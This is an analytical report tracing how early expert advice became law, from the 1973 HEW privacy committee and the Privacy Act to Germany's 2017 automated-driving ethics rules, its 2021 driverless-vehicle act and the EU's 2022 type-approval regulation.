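# What happened to early government ethics advice on automated driving, drones and algorithmic decisions

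## What the commissions were and how their influence can be traced

From about 2015, governments in Europe and North America asked expert bodies how machines should behave when they take over tasks from people. The bodies considered cars that can do all the driving themselves, civilian drones, weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action, and software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people. None of these bodies could make rules, and most dissolved after delivering a report to a minister, a mayor or an agency. Some of their recommendations are now law, while others had no effect. The public record shows, at least in part, what happened to each recommendation and why.

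### Three kinds of advisory body

Governments appoint expert bodies for their knowledge and for the credibility that independent advice lends to a policy. But experts who can make a policy more effective and more legitimate can also propose one that the government does not want, as *Political and administrative control of expert groups* (Hesstvedt and Christensen, 2023) describes in its study of Norwegian advisory commissions. Governments can reduce this risk by choosing members carefully. Hesstvedt (2026) found that governments favour people from their own parties even on supposedly neutral commissions, especially just after a new cabinet takes office. If ministers pick advisers who already share their views, a later law may match the advice simply because both reflect what the ministers wanted, so the match alone does not show that the advice had influence.

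An ethics commission is a temporary expert body that a government appoints to advise on how a technology should be used. Its members usually come from several professions, and they produce a set of principles or recommendations. Only others can turn these into duties, and they are not required to.

A law reform commission works towards a statute from the start. The Law Commission for England and Wales is a permanent body, created by Parliament in 1965. Its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) lists a chair, four commissioners and around 83 staff, about three quarters of them in legal project roles. The Ministry of Justice provides the core budget of £5.16 million but has no part in the commissioners' judgements. The commissioners treat implementation as an important measure of their success, and Parliament enacted two of their bills, on arbitration and on digital assets, in 2025. The Law Commission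 also counts the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the British framework for self-driving cars, among its implemented projects. Ministers can reject its recommendations, but an Act of 2009 requires the responsible minister to tell Parliament how far the government has carried them out. The Lord Chancellor's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations*, the tenth such report, has a heading for decisions not to implement.

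A rulemaking committee advises a regulator that already has the power to issue a binding rule. It usually considers a narrow question, such as who must register, by what date and with what information. Members often come from the industry that the rule will cover. They bring practical knowledge and some advance consent from the industry, but may also tilt the advice towards what it will accept. Because the regulator needs no new legal power, the committee's advice can become binding in far fewer steps than an ethics commission's.

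### Four possible outcomes

A recommendation can become binding law, meaning a statute or regulation that a court or regulator can enforce. It can enter a technical standard, a specification published by a standards body, which is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It can change engineering practice, meaning what developers design, test and record, whether or not a rule requires it. Or it can remain symbolic, meaning that officials welcome or adopt it in words but no duty, standard or design changes.

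One piece of advice can have several of these outcomes. If a commission recommends that an automated vehicle record whether the person or the system was driving, a legislature may require the record, a standards body may set its format, and engineers may build the recorder before either acts. One outcome can also occur without another, as when a statute imposes a duty that few people ever invoke. The outcomes can change too, because a legislature can repeal a rule, a court can strike it down, and an agency can rewrite it, so any assessment of a recommendation needs a date.

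### Four tests of influence

Tracing influence means testing whether advice caused a later rule. The easiest way to begin is to compare the recommendation with the rule and look for phrases, lists and categories that appear in both. Shared words such as "safety" or "transparency" prove little because nearly everybody uses them, but an unusual phrase or an arbitrary number in both texts is much better evidence.

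The order of dates can rule out influence but cannot prove it. Advice published after a rule was final cannot have shaped that rule, and a rule already in draft when the commission first met may have shaped the advice. A committee report, explanatory note or minister's speech that names the advice as a source is more direct evidence, because it shows what officials were reading. But politicians have reasons to credit a respected body for something they would have done anyway.

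The hardest test is whether something else explains the rule equally well, such as an earlier study, a scandal, a foreign law or pressure from an industry. An analyst has to ask what the rule would have looked like if the commission had never met, and the answer is always partly a judgement.

### A worked example: the 1973 committee and the Privacy Act

One American precedent is documented well enough to apply all four tests. In the early 1970s Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), set up an advisory committee on automated personal data systems, the computer files that agencies and companies were building on individuals. The committee did the work of an ethics commission, though nobody called it one. Richardson asked it about possible harms, safeguards and means of redress, and about the use of Social Security numbers. Its members included two state legislators,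 a union official, the Harvard law professor Arthur Miller and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the Rand Corporation, was chairman by the end. By their own account, most members felt no urgency at the first meetings, in the spring of 1972, but came to see the issue as urgent after hearing more than 100 witnesses.

The committee's report, HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, came out in July 1973 and rested on five principles:

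- No organisation may keep a personal data system whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record about them contains and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop information they gave for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
- Any organisation that holds personal data must make sure the data are reliable for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

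Besides stating principles, Ware's committee drafted numbered "safeguard requirements", down to the nine items that a yearly public notice should contain, and asked Congress to enact them as a Code of Fair Information Practice. The *Privacy Act of 1974* gave people rights over the records that federal agencies hold about them. The two texts share a good deal of language.

| Subject | The committee's text, 1973 | Privacy Act, 1974 |
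|---|---|---|
| New uses of old data | "used or made available for other purposes without his consent" | "used or made available for another purpose without his consent" |
| Public notice | "the existence and character of its system once each year" | "at least annually a notice of the existence and character of the system" |
| Access | "in a form comprehensible to him" | "in a form comprehensible to him" |
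| Security | "any anticipated threats or hazards to the security of the system" | "any anticipated threats or hazards to their security or integrity" |

Only the first row comes from the five principles. The other three come from the detailed requirements and are stronger evidence, because a drafter working from ideas in general circulation would hardly write "in a form comprehensible to him" by chance. Unless both texts copied something older, the people who wrote the statute were working from the committee's draft. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* (Bushkin and Schaen, 1975), a manual for agencies that had to comply with the new law, matched each of the five principles to provisions of the Act.

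The dates are also consistent with the report having influenced the law. The Senate held hearings on the bill in June 1974, eleven months after the report. It passed its version on 21 November, the House passed its own on 11 December, and President Ford signed the compromise on 31 December. But Bushkin and Schaen trace the roots of the law back to House hearings in 1965, so the committee joined a debate that was already several years old.

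Official sources often acknowledge the influence of the HEW committee's 1973 report on the Privacy Act. *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974), from the Committee on Government Operations, reproduced the five principles in full and used the HEW committee's arguments to defend a broad right of access. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) states more directly that Congress "relied on" the 1973 report. It also notes that Carole Parsons, the HEW committee's associate executive director, later oversaw the legislative process from the White House. However, the Senate report states that the bill did not rest solely on any one study. It also explains the Senate's bill rather than the final Act, which was a compromise that congressional staff put together in haste, without a formal conference committee, in the last days of the session.

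The HEW committee had serious rivals as an influence on the Act. Alan Westin had directed a National Academy of Sciences project that reported in 1972, and its priorities included rights of notice, access and challenge, tighter rules for sharing data, and limits on the Social Security number. Senator Sam Ervin's subcommittee on constitutional rights had spent four years surveying federal data banks and had reached similar conclusions. Almost every witness at the 1974 hearings cited the Watergate revelations as a reason to act at once. Congress had also investigated the Army's surveillance of civilians, and that inquiry explains better than the HEW committee's work why the Act bars agencies, with narrow exceptions, from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. None of the committee's five principles limits what a government may collect, and the senators said that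 on this point the work of executive-branch study groups needed to be supplemented with citizens' complaints and evidence from congressional inquiries.

Some federal privacy law would probably have passed in the mid-1970s without the HEW committee. Watergate and the congressional investigations explain the Privacy Act's timing and its focus on government. The committee supplied much of the law's structure and some of its sentences. The documents support this narrower claim better than the one in the Association of Public Data Users' *Primer on the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026), which calls the committee's 1973 report "arguably the most influential" that any federal advisory committee has produced.

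### What Congress left out

The largest loss was in coverage. The committee wanted the Code to apply to all automated personal data systems, public and private. The Senate bill was at first even broader, but the Government Operations Committee narrowed it. Businesses had objected to the cost. Westin thought it impractical and dangerous to regulate tens or hundreds of thousands of files of every kind, and even Richardson advised further inquiry before Congress legislated for private industry. The senators said they narrowed the bill because they lacked time and a full hearing record. Unlike the proposed Code, the Act covers paper files as well as computer files. But it binds only federal agencies and their contractors, protects only citizens and permanent residents, and for most purposes applies only to records that an agency actually retrieves by a name or other personal identifier.

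Congress also loosened the rule on consent. The HEW committee would have required explicit consent for any use outside the stated purposes, as the individual reasonably understood them. The Act of 1974 had eleven exceptions to consent. One of them, "routine use", lets an agency disclose a record for any purpose compatible with the one for which it collected the record. Each agency publishes its own list of routine uses, so it has a large say in what the rule allows it to do. The CIA and agencies that enforce criminal law may exempt whole record systems from most of the Act, although the HEW committee had expected good grounds for denying access to be rare.

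The Act also provided narrower remedies than the committee had proposed. The committee had called for civil and criminal penalties for any violation, injunctions, punitive damages and class actions. Under the Act, a person can sue to see or amend a record, but can recover damages only if the violation was intentional or wilful. Those damages are limited to actual losses, with a minimum of $1,000, plus costs and legal fees. Only a few offences are criminal, each with a maximum fine of $5,000.

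The advice on Social Security numbers had the most erratic course. The HEW committee wanted people to have a legal right to withhold their number from anyone not specifically authorized by federal statute to ask for it. The first version of the Senate bill had a similar clause. Federal departments, banks and other businesses warned of enormous reprogramming costs, and the senators removed the clause by eight votes to one. Part of it was back by December, so an analyst who stopped in September would have recorded a failure. The final Act forbids federal, state and local agencies to deny people a right or benefit for withholding the number, except where a federal statute requires it or an older record system already demanded it. Private companies could still require the number.

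The committee also asked Congress to amend the Freedom of Information Act so that agencies would need a person's consent before releasing exempt personal data. The Privacy Act now provides much of that protection, so a search for matching words would miss that the recommendation was partly met. As APDU explains, where the Freedom of Information Act allows an agency to withhold a record, the Privacy Act requires it to.

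Even the provisions that survived intact have affected practice unevenly. Agencies must log most disclosures outside the agency so that people can trace who has received their records. APDU calls the log essential for this, but says it is rarely requested and often overlooked.

Congress ordered another study for the private sector. The Privacy Protection Study Commission's *The Privacy Act of 1974* describes the mandate as recommending how far the Act's principles should extend to other organisations. Ware was the commission's vice chairman and Parsons its executive director. In 1977 the commission proposed fair information rules for consumer credit, banking, insurance and medical care. The Congressional Research Service (2004) describes the response in Congress as largely positive and counts some 200 bills that took up the recommendations. The Department of Justice concludes that the recommendations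 did not result in further legislation. On that account, the 1977 advice was symbolic in the sense defined above, despite this response and although the commission had much the same leadership as the 1973 committee.

The principles eventually reached private companies. The Department of Justice names them as the basis of later American laws on financial and medical privacy and of the European Union's 2016 data protection regulation. Each of those laws also had its own sponsors and other sources, so the evidence from 1974 is not enough to determine how much Ware's committee influenced it.

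### The cases

The same tests apply to seven strands of more recent advice. Two concern Germany's 2017 ethics rules for automated driving. One covers the 2021 law, and the other covers the rules' later influence on international vehicle regulation, standards and driving software. The remaining five are the British Law Commissions' work on automated vehicles, American advice on civilian drones, the Pentagon's AI principles, New York City's task force on automated decisions, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission, whose report preceded the European AI Act. The law reform and rulemaking bodies are included to show what a different mandate produces. All seven strands were chosen because they are well documented, so they are not a random sample. Commissions that a government quietly shelved tend to leave fewer records, so the share of successes among these seven does not show how often such advice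 succeeds in general.

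## Germany's 2017 ethics rules for automated driving and the law of 2021

In 2016 Alexander Dobrindt, the German transport minister, appointed a commission to work out "the necessary ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving". Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its 14 members first met on 30 September. They included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, a board member of Daimler, Volkswagen's head of research, the president of the motorists' club ADAC and the chairman of the national federation of consumer organisations. The commission held five plenary meetings, questioned outside experts in January 2017 and took test drives in experimental cars from several manufacturers.

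Their report, the BMVI Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. (BMVI is short for the ministry's German name.) Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented it on 20 June 2017, according to *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), a notice from acatech, the German academy of engineering. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles contained some of these rules almost word for word and others in a weaker form, and left out a few.

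Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some situations, but a driver must take over when the system reaches its limits. At Level 4, it can do all the driving under defined conditions and bring itself to safety without help. At Level 5, it can drive anywhere. The commission wrote mainly about Levels 4 and 5, which were not yet on the market.

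### The 20 rules

The first six rules set the conditions under which the state may allow automated driving. The main purpose of automated driving is safety for all road users (rule 1). The state may license a system only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the commissioners called a "positive balance of risks" (rule 2). A system that meets this condition may still cause some accidents, and public authorities must license and monitor it (rule 3). The commissioners did not say how much safer than human drivers a system must be, or how to show this reliably. Rule 4 balances personal freedom against the safety of others. Under rule 5, cars should drive defensively so that dilemmas do not arise in the first place. Under rule 6, society may have an ethical duty to introduce the technology, but a legal duty to use it is questionable.

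Rules 7 to 9 deal with accidents that the car can no longer avoid. Rule 7 puts human life first and requires manufacturers to program the car to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. The commissioners knew that this could have bad results, such as an oil spill if the car damaged a road tanker. They kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

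Rule 8 concerns a choice between one human life and another. The commissioners did not believe anyone could program such a choice in a way that is beyond ethical question. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may later find, in light of the circumstances, that the driver was not culpable. A programmer has to write a general rule in advance, and the commissioners saw no ready way to derive one from judgments made after the event. They also wanted an independent federal agency to collect and study the lessons of accidents.

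Rule 9 has four parts:

- The software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It must not offset victims against one another, which means treating one person's death as an acceptable price for saving others.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

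Rules 10 and 11 shift responsibility from the motorist towards manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that decide on roads and law. The ordinary principles of product liability apply, so manufacturers must keep monitoring and improving cars they have already delivered. Under rule 12, the public should be informed and an independent body should review guidance on programming. Rules 13 and 14 are warnings against the total surveillance of road users and against hacking. Under rule 15, a vehicle's keeper (the person or company that runs it) and its users decide whether anyone else may have its data.

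When a car and its driver share the driving, rule 16 requires the car to show at every moment which is in control, and to record it. Under rule 17, engineers should make abrupt handovers to the driver almost unnecessary. Rule 18 restricts systems that keep learning on the road. Rule 19 requires the car to reach a "safe condition" by itself in an emergency, and rule 20 adds automated driving to driving lessons.

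Some of the rules are easier for a legislator to use than others. The first reactions in the Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* included the complaint that many were rather abstract descriptions of a desired state, with much practical work still to do. The commission's proposal for an accident agency was more concrete and won support there. The ministry's scientific advisory board was about to publish the same idea.

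### What the dates rule out

An amendment to the Road Traffic Act took effect on 21 June 2017, one day after the ethics commission's report appeared. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance* mentions both events in one sentence, but the published rules cannot have been the source of the amendment. The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 101. Sitzung* (2017) shows that the parliament's transport committee held its hearing on the bill on 20 March, three months before the commission published anything. Officials may have heard some of the commission's thinking by then, since it met at the ministry.

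The amendment permitted driving functions that still need a driver ready to take over. According to the Bundestag's research service, driving at Level 3 had until then been unlawful or at least legally doubtful, because it allows the driver to attend to other things. The amendment also required cars to store data on the switch between driver and system. Rule 16 came later, so it cannot explain that requirement. In February 2020 the federal government told parliament that no model had yet received approval under the new provisions (Bundesregierung 2020). The ministry had also not issued the ordinance on data storage, mainly because it was waiting for technical rules from the United Nations.

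The government responded to the commission with an action plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In it, the Bundesregierung (2017) welcomed the commission's report and promised to keep road traffic law under review, to let drivers decide in principle who receives their data, and not to force anyone to use automated cars. It also planned to have a catalogue of traffic scenarios drawn up for a neutral body, continue studying dilemmas, and prepare for a public institution to accompany that work.

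The government's last and most specific promise in the plan was to create a legal framework for programming "driving computers" that made the principles for unavoidable accidents binding. The plan named three principles: avoid such situations as far as possible, put preventing injury before preventing property damage, and never grade people by personal features. The plan's summary of the report includes the ban on offsetting victims, but the three principles do not.

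Two and a half years later, members of the Green party asked what had become of the plan. The government replied that it had given both the scenario catalogue and the study of dilemmas to the Federal Highway Research Institute, an existing agency, whose findings would help to decide whether the law needed changing. The minister had announced a bill on autonomous driving for spring 2019, but the draft was now due in spring 2020. The government cited a promise in the coalition agreement as the reason for the bill, whose main aim was to let driverless shuttles run in regular service. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill that reached parliament in March 2021, warned that further delay would endanger Germany's leading position in the technology. Industrial policy therefore explains the timing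 of the 2021 law better than the ethics report does, much as Watergate explains the timing of the American Privacy Act.

### What the law kept, weakened and left out

In the memorandum accompanying the bill, the German government wrote that the clause on unavoidable accidents was meant to take account of the commission's essential finding on dilemmas. The memorandum cites recommendation 7 by number and gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics, the same list as in rule 9. The final wording of the clause is almost identical to the bill's. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) prints the final text in German and English. Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics in Munich, was a member of the commission.

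| Subject and rule | What the 2021 legislation provides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Public licensing (3) | The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and a regional authority approves the area where it may drive | Carried over |
| Less harm than human driving (2) | A list of technical abilities, without any comparison with human drivers | Weakened |
| Human life first (7) | Protection of human life has "the highest priority"; no mention of animals | Carried over |
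| No choice by personal features (9) | No weighting by "personal characteristics" when lives are at risk; examples only in the memorandum | Carried over, with less detail |
| No offsetting of victims (9) | No provision | Omitted |
| No sacrifice of uninvolved people (9) | No general provision, but the vehicle must refuse a remote instruction that would endanger anyone | Mostly omitted |
| Independent accident agency (8) | No new agency; the licensing authority may share non-personal data for accident research | Omitted |
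| Liability of manufacturers and operators (10) | The keeper remains liable; manufacturers gain safety duties | Weakened |
| Records of who is in control (16) | The keeper must store 13 kinds of data, including when the autonomous function was on | Carried over, but already in the 2017 amendment |
| Control over data (15) | The manufacturer must explain privacy settings and offer choices; authorities may demand the stored data | Weakened |
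| Protection against hacking (14) | The manufacturer must prove that the vehicle's electronics are secure against attack | Carried over |
| Limits on self-learning systems (18) | No specific provision | Omitted |
| Safe condition in an emergency (19) | The "minimal-risk state" | Carried over |

The accident clause is the best evidence that the ethics rules influenced the law. It requires a system that avoids and reduces harm, ranks human life above other legal interests, and gives no weight to personal characteristics. These are the three principles of the 2017 action plan, in the same order. This also suggests that the cabinet dropped the ban on offsetting in its plan, two months after the report, and that the ban was not lost in a late compromise in parliament. The commissioners had not fully agreed on the question and had asked for more research, which is probably why the government promised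 research instead of a rule.

The 2021 act narrowed even the parts of the ethics rules that it kept. Rule 9 forbids distinctions by personal features in any unavoidable accident. The act's version applies only when human lives are in danger, so it does not cover a choice about which of two people to injure slightly. Rule 7 covers personal injury in general, but the act gives highest priority only to human life and otherwise requires the system to consider the "importance" of the interests at stake.

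Dropping the safety comparison may matter more in practice, because the comparison would apply to every vehicle and not only to rare accidents. Under the bill, a vehicle has to obey the traffic rules, recognise its own limits and stop safely. A vehicle could have all the listed abilities and still cause more harm than the drivers it replaced. The government expected automated vehicles to cause less harm, but it did not make this a condition of approval.

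The justice ministers of the German states concluded in June 2019 that autonomous systems in road traffic needed no new form of strict liability. In 2020 the government explained that European legislation on defective products left the power to change product liability rules mostly with the European Union. The 2021 bill therefore extended the existing liability of vehicle keepers. It removed an exemption for vehicles that go no faster than 20 kilometres an hour, which would have covered many slow shuttles, and required keepers to insure the person who supervises the vehicle.

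Parliament strengthened the data clause. The May 2021 version, printed by the Bundesrat (2021), the chamber of the federal states, required manufacturers to equip vehicles so that keepers could store the data, and required the software to offer privacy choices. But the commission had wanted users as well as keepers to decide, and the clause gives a passenger in a company's shuttle no setting to change. The duty to store safety data is easier to reconcile with the commission's report, which accepted that parliament might regulate data needed to control the vehicle.

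### The minimal-risk state and technical supervision

Under the act, a driverless vehicle that cannot continue must enter a minimal-risk state, in which it stops at the safest possible place and switches on its hazard lights. It must do this when it has a serious technical fault, reaches the edge of its approved area, loses its secure radio link or could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. According to the memorandum, the response should fit the fault, so a vehicle with a minor problem should stop at the next good place rather than brake hard in traffic. The bill had defined the state by the safety of other road users and third parties, and the final definition, which Kriebitz and colleagues quote, also includes the vehicle's occupants.

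A human technical supervisor, usually in a control centre, can switch off the autonomous function and approve unusual manoeuvres. For example, if a broken-down lorry blocks a lane beside a solid white line, the vehicle stops, proposes a way round and sends the supervisor data about the scene. If the supervisor approves the manoeuvre, the vehicle carries it out by itself. If the supervisor orders something that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must enter the minimal-risk state.

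The supervisor need not watch continuously and may be responsible for several vehicles. In the bill, the government required the supervisor to be a natural person because it feared that an institution's internal organisation might interfere with the supervisor's duties. The minimal-risk state corresponds closely to rule 19, but none of the commission's 20 rules requires a remote supervisor. According to the memorandum, that requirement came instead from the Vienna Convention, the 1968 treaty on road traffic, under which a person had to be able to deactivate the vehicle.

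### A choice between one person and two

Suppose a driverless shuttle comes round a bend, finds two people in its lane and cannot stop in time. It will kill both if it stays in its lane, or one person on the pavement if it swerves. Rule 7 does not settle the choice, because human lives are at risk either way, and rule 9 forbids the software to consider anyone's age. Swerving would sacrifice a person who was otherwise safe to save the other two, which the BMVI Ethics Commission rejected even in an emergency. The rules therefore prohibit the swerve, but they do not make it right to kill the two, since the commissioners regarded any killing by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong.

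In another case, all three people are in the road and the shuttle is certain to hit either the one or the two, so all of them are already in danger. The commissioners thought it "would appear reasonable" to choose the course that kills the fewest people, but they could not reach full agreement and recommended further studies.

The commissioners based their argument for reducing the number of victims on the situation before anyone knows who will be in it. If a person is equally likely to be any of the three, a policy of hitting the one instead of the two lowers that person's chance of being hit from two in three to one in three, so everyone has a reason to prefer it in advance. The commissioners compared this with compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk although it will harm a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. They thought that such programming could respect human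 dignity if it reduced every road user's risk equally.

That condition is hard to meet. If the single victim is usually a pedestrian on a pavement and the two are usually in a car, pedestrians bear a risk that benefits others. More seriously, the same argument seems to favour the swerve in the first case, which the commissioners refused to allow. A manufacturer can follow both parts of their advice only if the software can distinguish people already in danger from people its own manoeuvre would endanger. The commissioners noted that no system could yet reliably assess the consequences of an accident.

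The act does not resolve either case. Its requirement to reduce harm could favour hitting one person instead of two. But its priority for human life does not rank two lives above one, and its rule against weighing people by personal characteristics hardly covers being alone. The memorandum points towards the stricter view, because it refers to human dignity, the right to life and the considerations the commission took up. The technical supervisor cannot help either, since the memorandum leaves sudden events in traffic entirely to the vehicle.

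The government defended the general wording by arguing that no list of dilemmas could be complete and that an abstract rule would at least give programmers a framework. That is a fair reason not to regulate every case, but it does not explain why the bill left out whether the number of people at risk should count, which one general sentence could have settled. For a transitional period, the bill also let the licensing authority accept a manufacturer's own declaration that it met requirements officials could not yet test. A manufacturer might therefore have to interpret the clause and also vouch for its own compliance.

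### The constitution as a rival explanation

German constitutional law could explain much of the accident clause even if the commission had no influence. In February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision of the Aviation Security Act that would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments. The commissioners discussed this judgment and advised lawmakers to observe it, although they noted that lawyers and philosophers dispute it. The bill's memorandum also cites the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and life. Kriebitz and colleagues conclude that the commission's rules largely reflect the court's positions.

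A government that legislated on these accidents would therefore probably have put life before property and refused to rank people by age or sex, whatever its advisers recommended. But the act's text matches the commission's report more closely than it matches the case law. The act omits the ban on offsetting lives, the point that follows most directly from the 2006 judgment. Drafters may have thought it unnecessary to repeat what the constitution already required, though that reasoning would also have applied to the rule against discrimination by personal characteristics, which the act includes. Nor did the court's decisions oblige parliament to put a rule for crash software into a traffic law. The commission put the subject on the government's agenda, the 2017 plan promised a binding rule, and the memorandum acknowledges the commission as the source. The commission's influence is therefore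 clearest in the existence and form of the clause, while the constitution accounts for much of its moral content.

### The objection that the act is too vague

Kriebitz and colleagues object that the act is less detailed than the commission's rules and does not define "personal characteristics". They ask whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from a pedestrian who obeys the law, since it is unclear whether breaking a traffic rule counts as a personal characteristic. They think it plausible that the act follows the court and the commission in refusing to offset lives against one another, but they want public authorities to say so clearly, because in their view companies lack the moral legitimacy to decide such questions.

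Lütge helped write the rules that the article uses as its standard, so he had some reason to prefer them to the act, but the comparison is accurate. The memorandum's examples of age, sex and constitution answer part of the objection, and a court could use them to interpret the clause. They are only examples, though, and neither they nor the commission's own list settles the case of the jaywalker.

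In 2022 Kriebitz and colleagues did not consider these gaps urgent, because the law was designed for a small number of public and commercial vehicles in approved areas. The government had assumed in its cost estimate that private citizens would not be keepers of such vehicles in the foreseeable future. The transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr) issued the detailed approval rules, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, in June 2022. Drechsel and Sayman (2026) report that the shuttle company MOIA and Berlin's public transport operator have been testing autonomous shuttles since October 2025. The industry now wants to operate on a larger scale. In its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom asks for simpler approval procedures, fewer duplicate tests and clearer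 responsibilities. Kriebitz and colleagues expect a clearer rule on unavoidable accidents to become more important if autonomous driving spreads in the private sector.

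## From the German rules to international vehicle rules, standards and driving software

About a year after the Bundestag passed the German act, a version of its accident clause became law across the European Union. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which applies directly in all member states, sets the conditions for type approval of fully automated vehicles. Type approval officially certifies that a vehicle design meets the rules before it goes on sale. The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, run between two fixed points, or park themselves in designated car parks. Member states may still regulate how these vehicles operate in traffic, so a vehicle with European approval remains subject to German rules on operation. The Commission followed the regulation with an amending act, *Commission Implementing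 Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in March 2026.

### The German clause in European law

| Subject | German act, 2021 | EU regulation, text of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of human life | "Highest priority" when harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable | "Highest priority" as part of normal driving |
| Personal characteristics | No weighting when a risk to human life is unavoidable | The same rule in almost the same words |
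| People outside the vehicle | No separate clause | Protection of their lives must not be "subordinated" to that of the occupants |
| Vulnerable road users | No separate clause | The system "should" take their vulnerability into account |
| Comparison with human drivers | None | Overall risk must be no higher than with a manually driven vehicle |

The European wording on personal characteristics matches the German text closely enough to identify it as the source. The European phrase "an unavoidable alternative risk to human life" is awkward in English because it is a word-for-word translation of "unvermeidbaren alternativen Gefährdung von Menschenleben", which Kriebitz and colleagues quote. The German "Gewichtung" and "vorsieht" also reappear, as "weighting" and "provide for". A drafter who started from the general idea of non-discrimination would hardly have written the same sentence.

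The dates are consistent with German influence on the regulation, but there is no official acknowledgement of it. None of the regulation's eight opening recitals, in which the Commission gives its reasons, mentions the German act or an ethics commission. The influence most likely came through government officials, because a committee of member-state representatives gave its opinion on the text before the Commission adopted it. The 2017 ethics rules therefore reached European law indirectly, in the form that German drafters had already narrowed. The regulation did not restore the ban on offsetting victims, which the German cabinet had dropped in 2017.

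The European clause on people outside the vehicle goes further than the German act. Suppose a driverless taxi with one passenger is about to hit a stationary lorry, and could save the passenger only by swerving into a pedestrian. The clause forbids the manufacturer to program the taxi to prefer its passenger simply because the passenger is inside, but it does not require the taxi to prefer the pedestrian. The German commission's rule 9 would forbid the swerve, because the pedestrian took no part in creating the risk. The European clause also protects people in other cars, who did take part, so it is closer to equal treatment than to the commission's special protection for people who were not involved.

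The sentence on vulnerability is weaker because it has "should" where the others have "shall". It may also conflict with the ban on weighing personal characteristics. A frail pedestrian of 80 is more likely than a healthy adult to die from the same impact, but age is one of the characteristics the German legislators had in mind. A system can treat every pedestrian as more vulnerable than a car's occupants without estimating anyone's age. In ordinary driving it can also leave a child more room, because the ban applies only when a risk to life is unavoidable. It is unclear whether the system may consider frailty in an emergency.

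The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) had objected that the draft regulation allowed driverless vehicles into towns without taking enough account of pedestrians and cyclists. ETSC also objected that the testing rules left out wheelchair users and e-scooters. The final regulation lists wheelchair users and scooters among the road users that a system must detect.

### The comparison with human drivers returns

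The EU regulation restored a weaker version of the safety comparison that German legislators had left out. Under the regulation, risk is "unreasonable" if its overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. Automated vehicles therefore need only be as safe as manually driven ones, whereas the German commission had wanted them to be safer.

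The manufacturer chooses how to prove this. A footnote in the regulation gives the example of one death per ten million hours of operation. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide for manufacturers and authorities, stresses that this figure is only one possibility. A manufacturer may count deaths per kilometre or per trip instead, and need not use accident data from services that are not truly comparable.

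The footnote's target would be hard to check on the road. DG GROW's *EU 2022/1426 & interpretation document and transition to large series* (2024), a presentation by the Commission's industry department, gave the limit on a vehicle series at that time as 1,500 vehicles. If each vehicle ran ten hours a day, the fleet would accumulate about 5.5 million hours a year. At the target rate it would cause one death roughly every 22 months, so several years without a death would prove little. Approval therefore has to rest mainly on simulations, track tests and the manufacturer's reasoning.

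### The European expert group of 2020

Before it wrote the regulation, the European Commission got its own ethics advice from 14 experts it had appointed. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, known for his research on public attitudes to crash dilemmas, led the group. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, appeared in September 2020 with 20 recommendations.

| Recommendations | What the experts wanted | Nearest provision in the 2022 regulation |
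|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Less physical harm; designs that prevent unsafe use | No increase in overall risk; analysis of foreseeable misuse |
| 3–4 | Standards for road tests; a review of traffic rules | Duty to obey existing traffic rules |
| 5–6 | Correction of unequal vulnerability; dilemmas handled through the distribution of risk | Vulnerability "should" count; no rule on distribution |
| 7–10 | Privacy, consent, protection of groups, information about data collection | Access to data left to other EU and national law |
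| 11–15 | No discriminatory service, algorithm audits, open data, less opacity, public participation | Audits of safety management only |
| 16–20 | Clear obligations, accountability, fair blame and compensation | Event records; liability left to other law |

Many of these proposals could not have been part of a vehicle approval rule, so their absence from the regulation does not mean that they failed. Those that do match the regulation are general, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The comparison with human driving, for instance, was already in the German rules of 2017.

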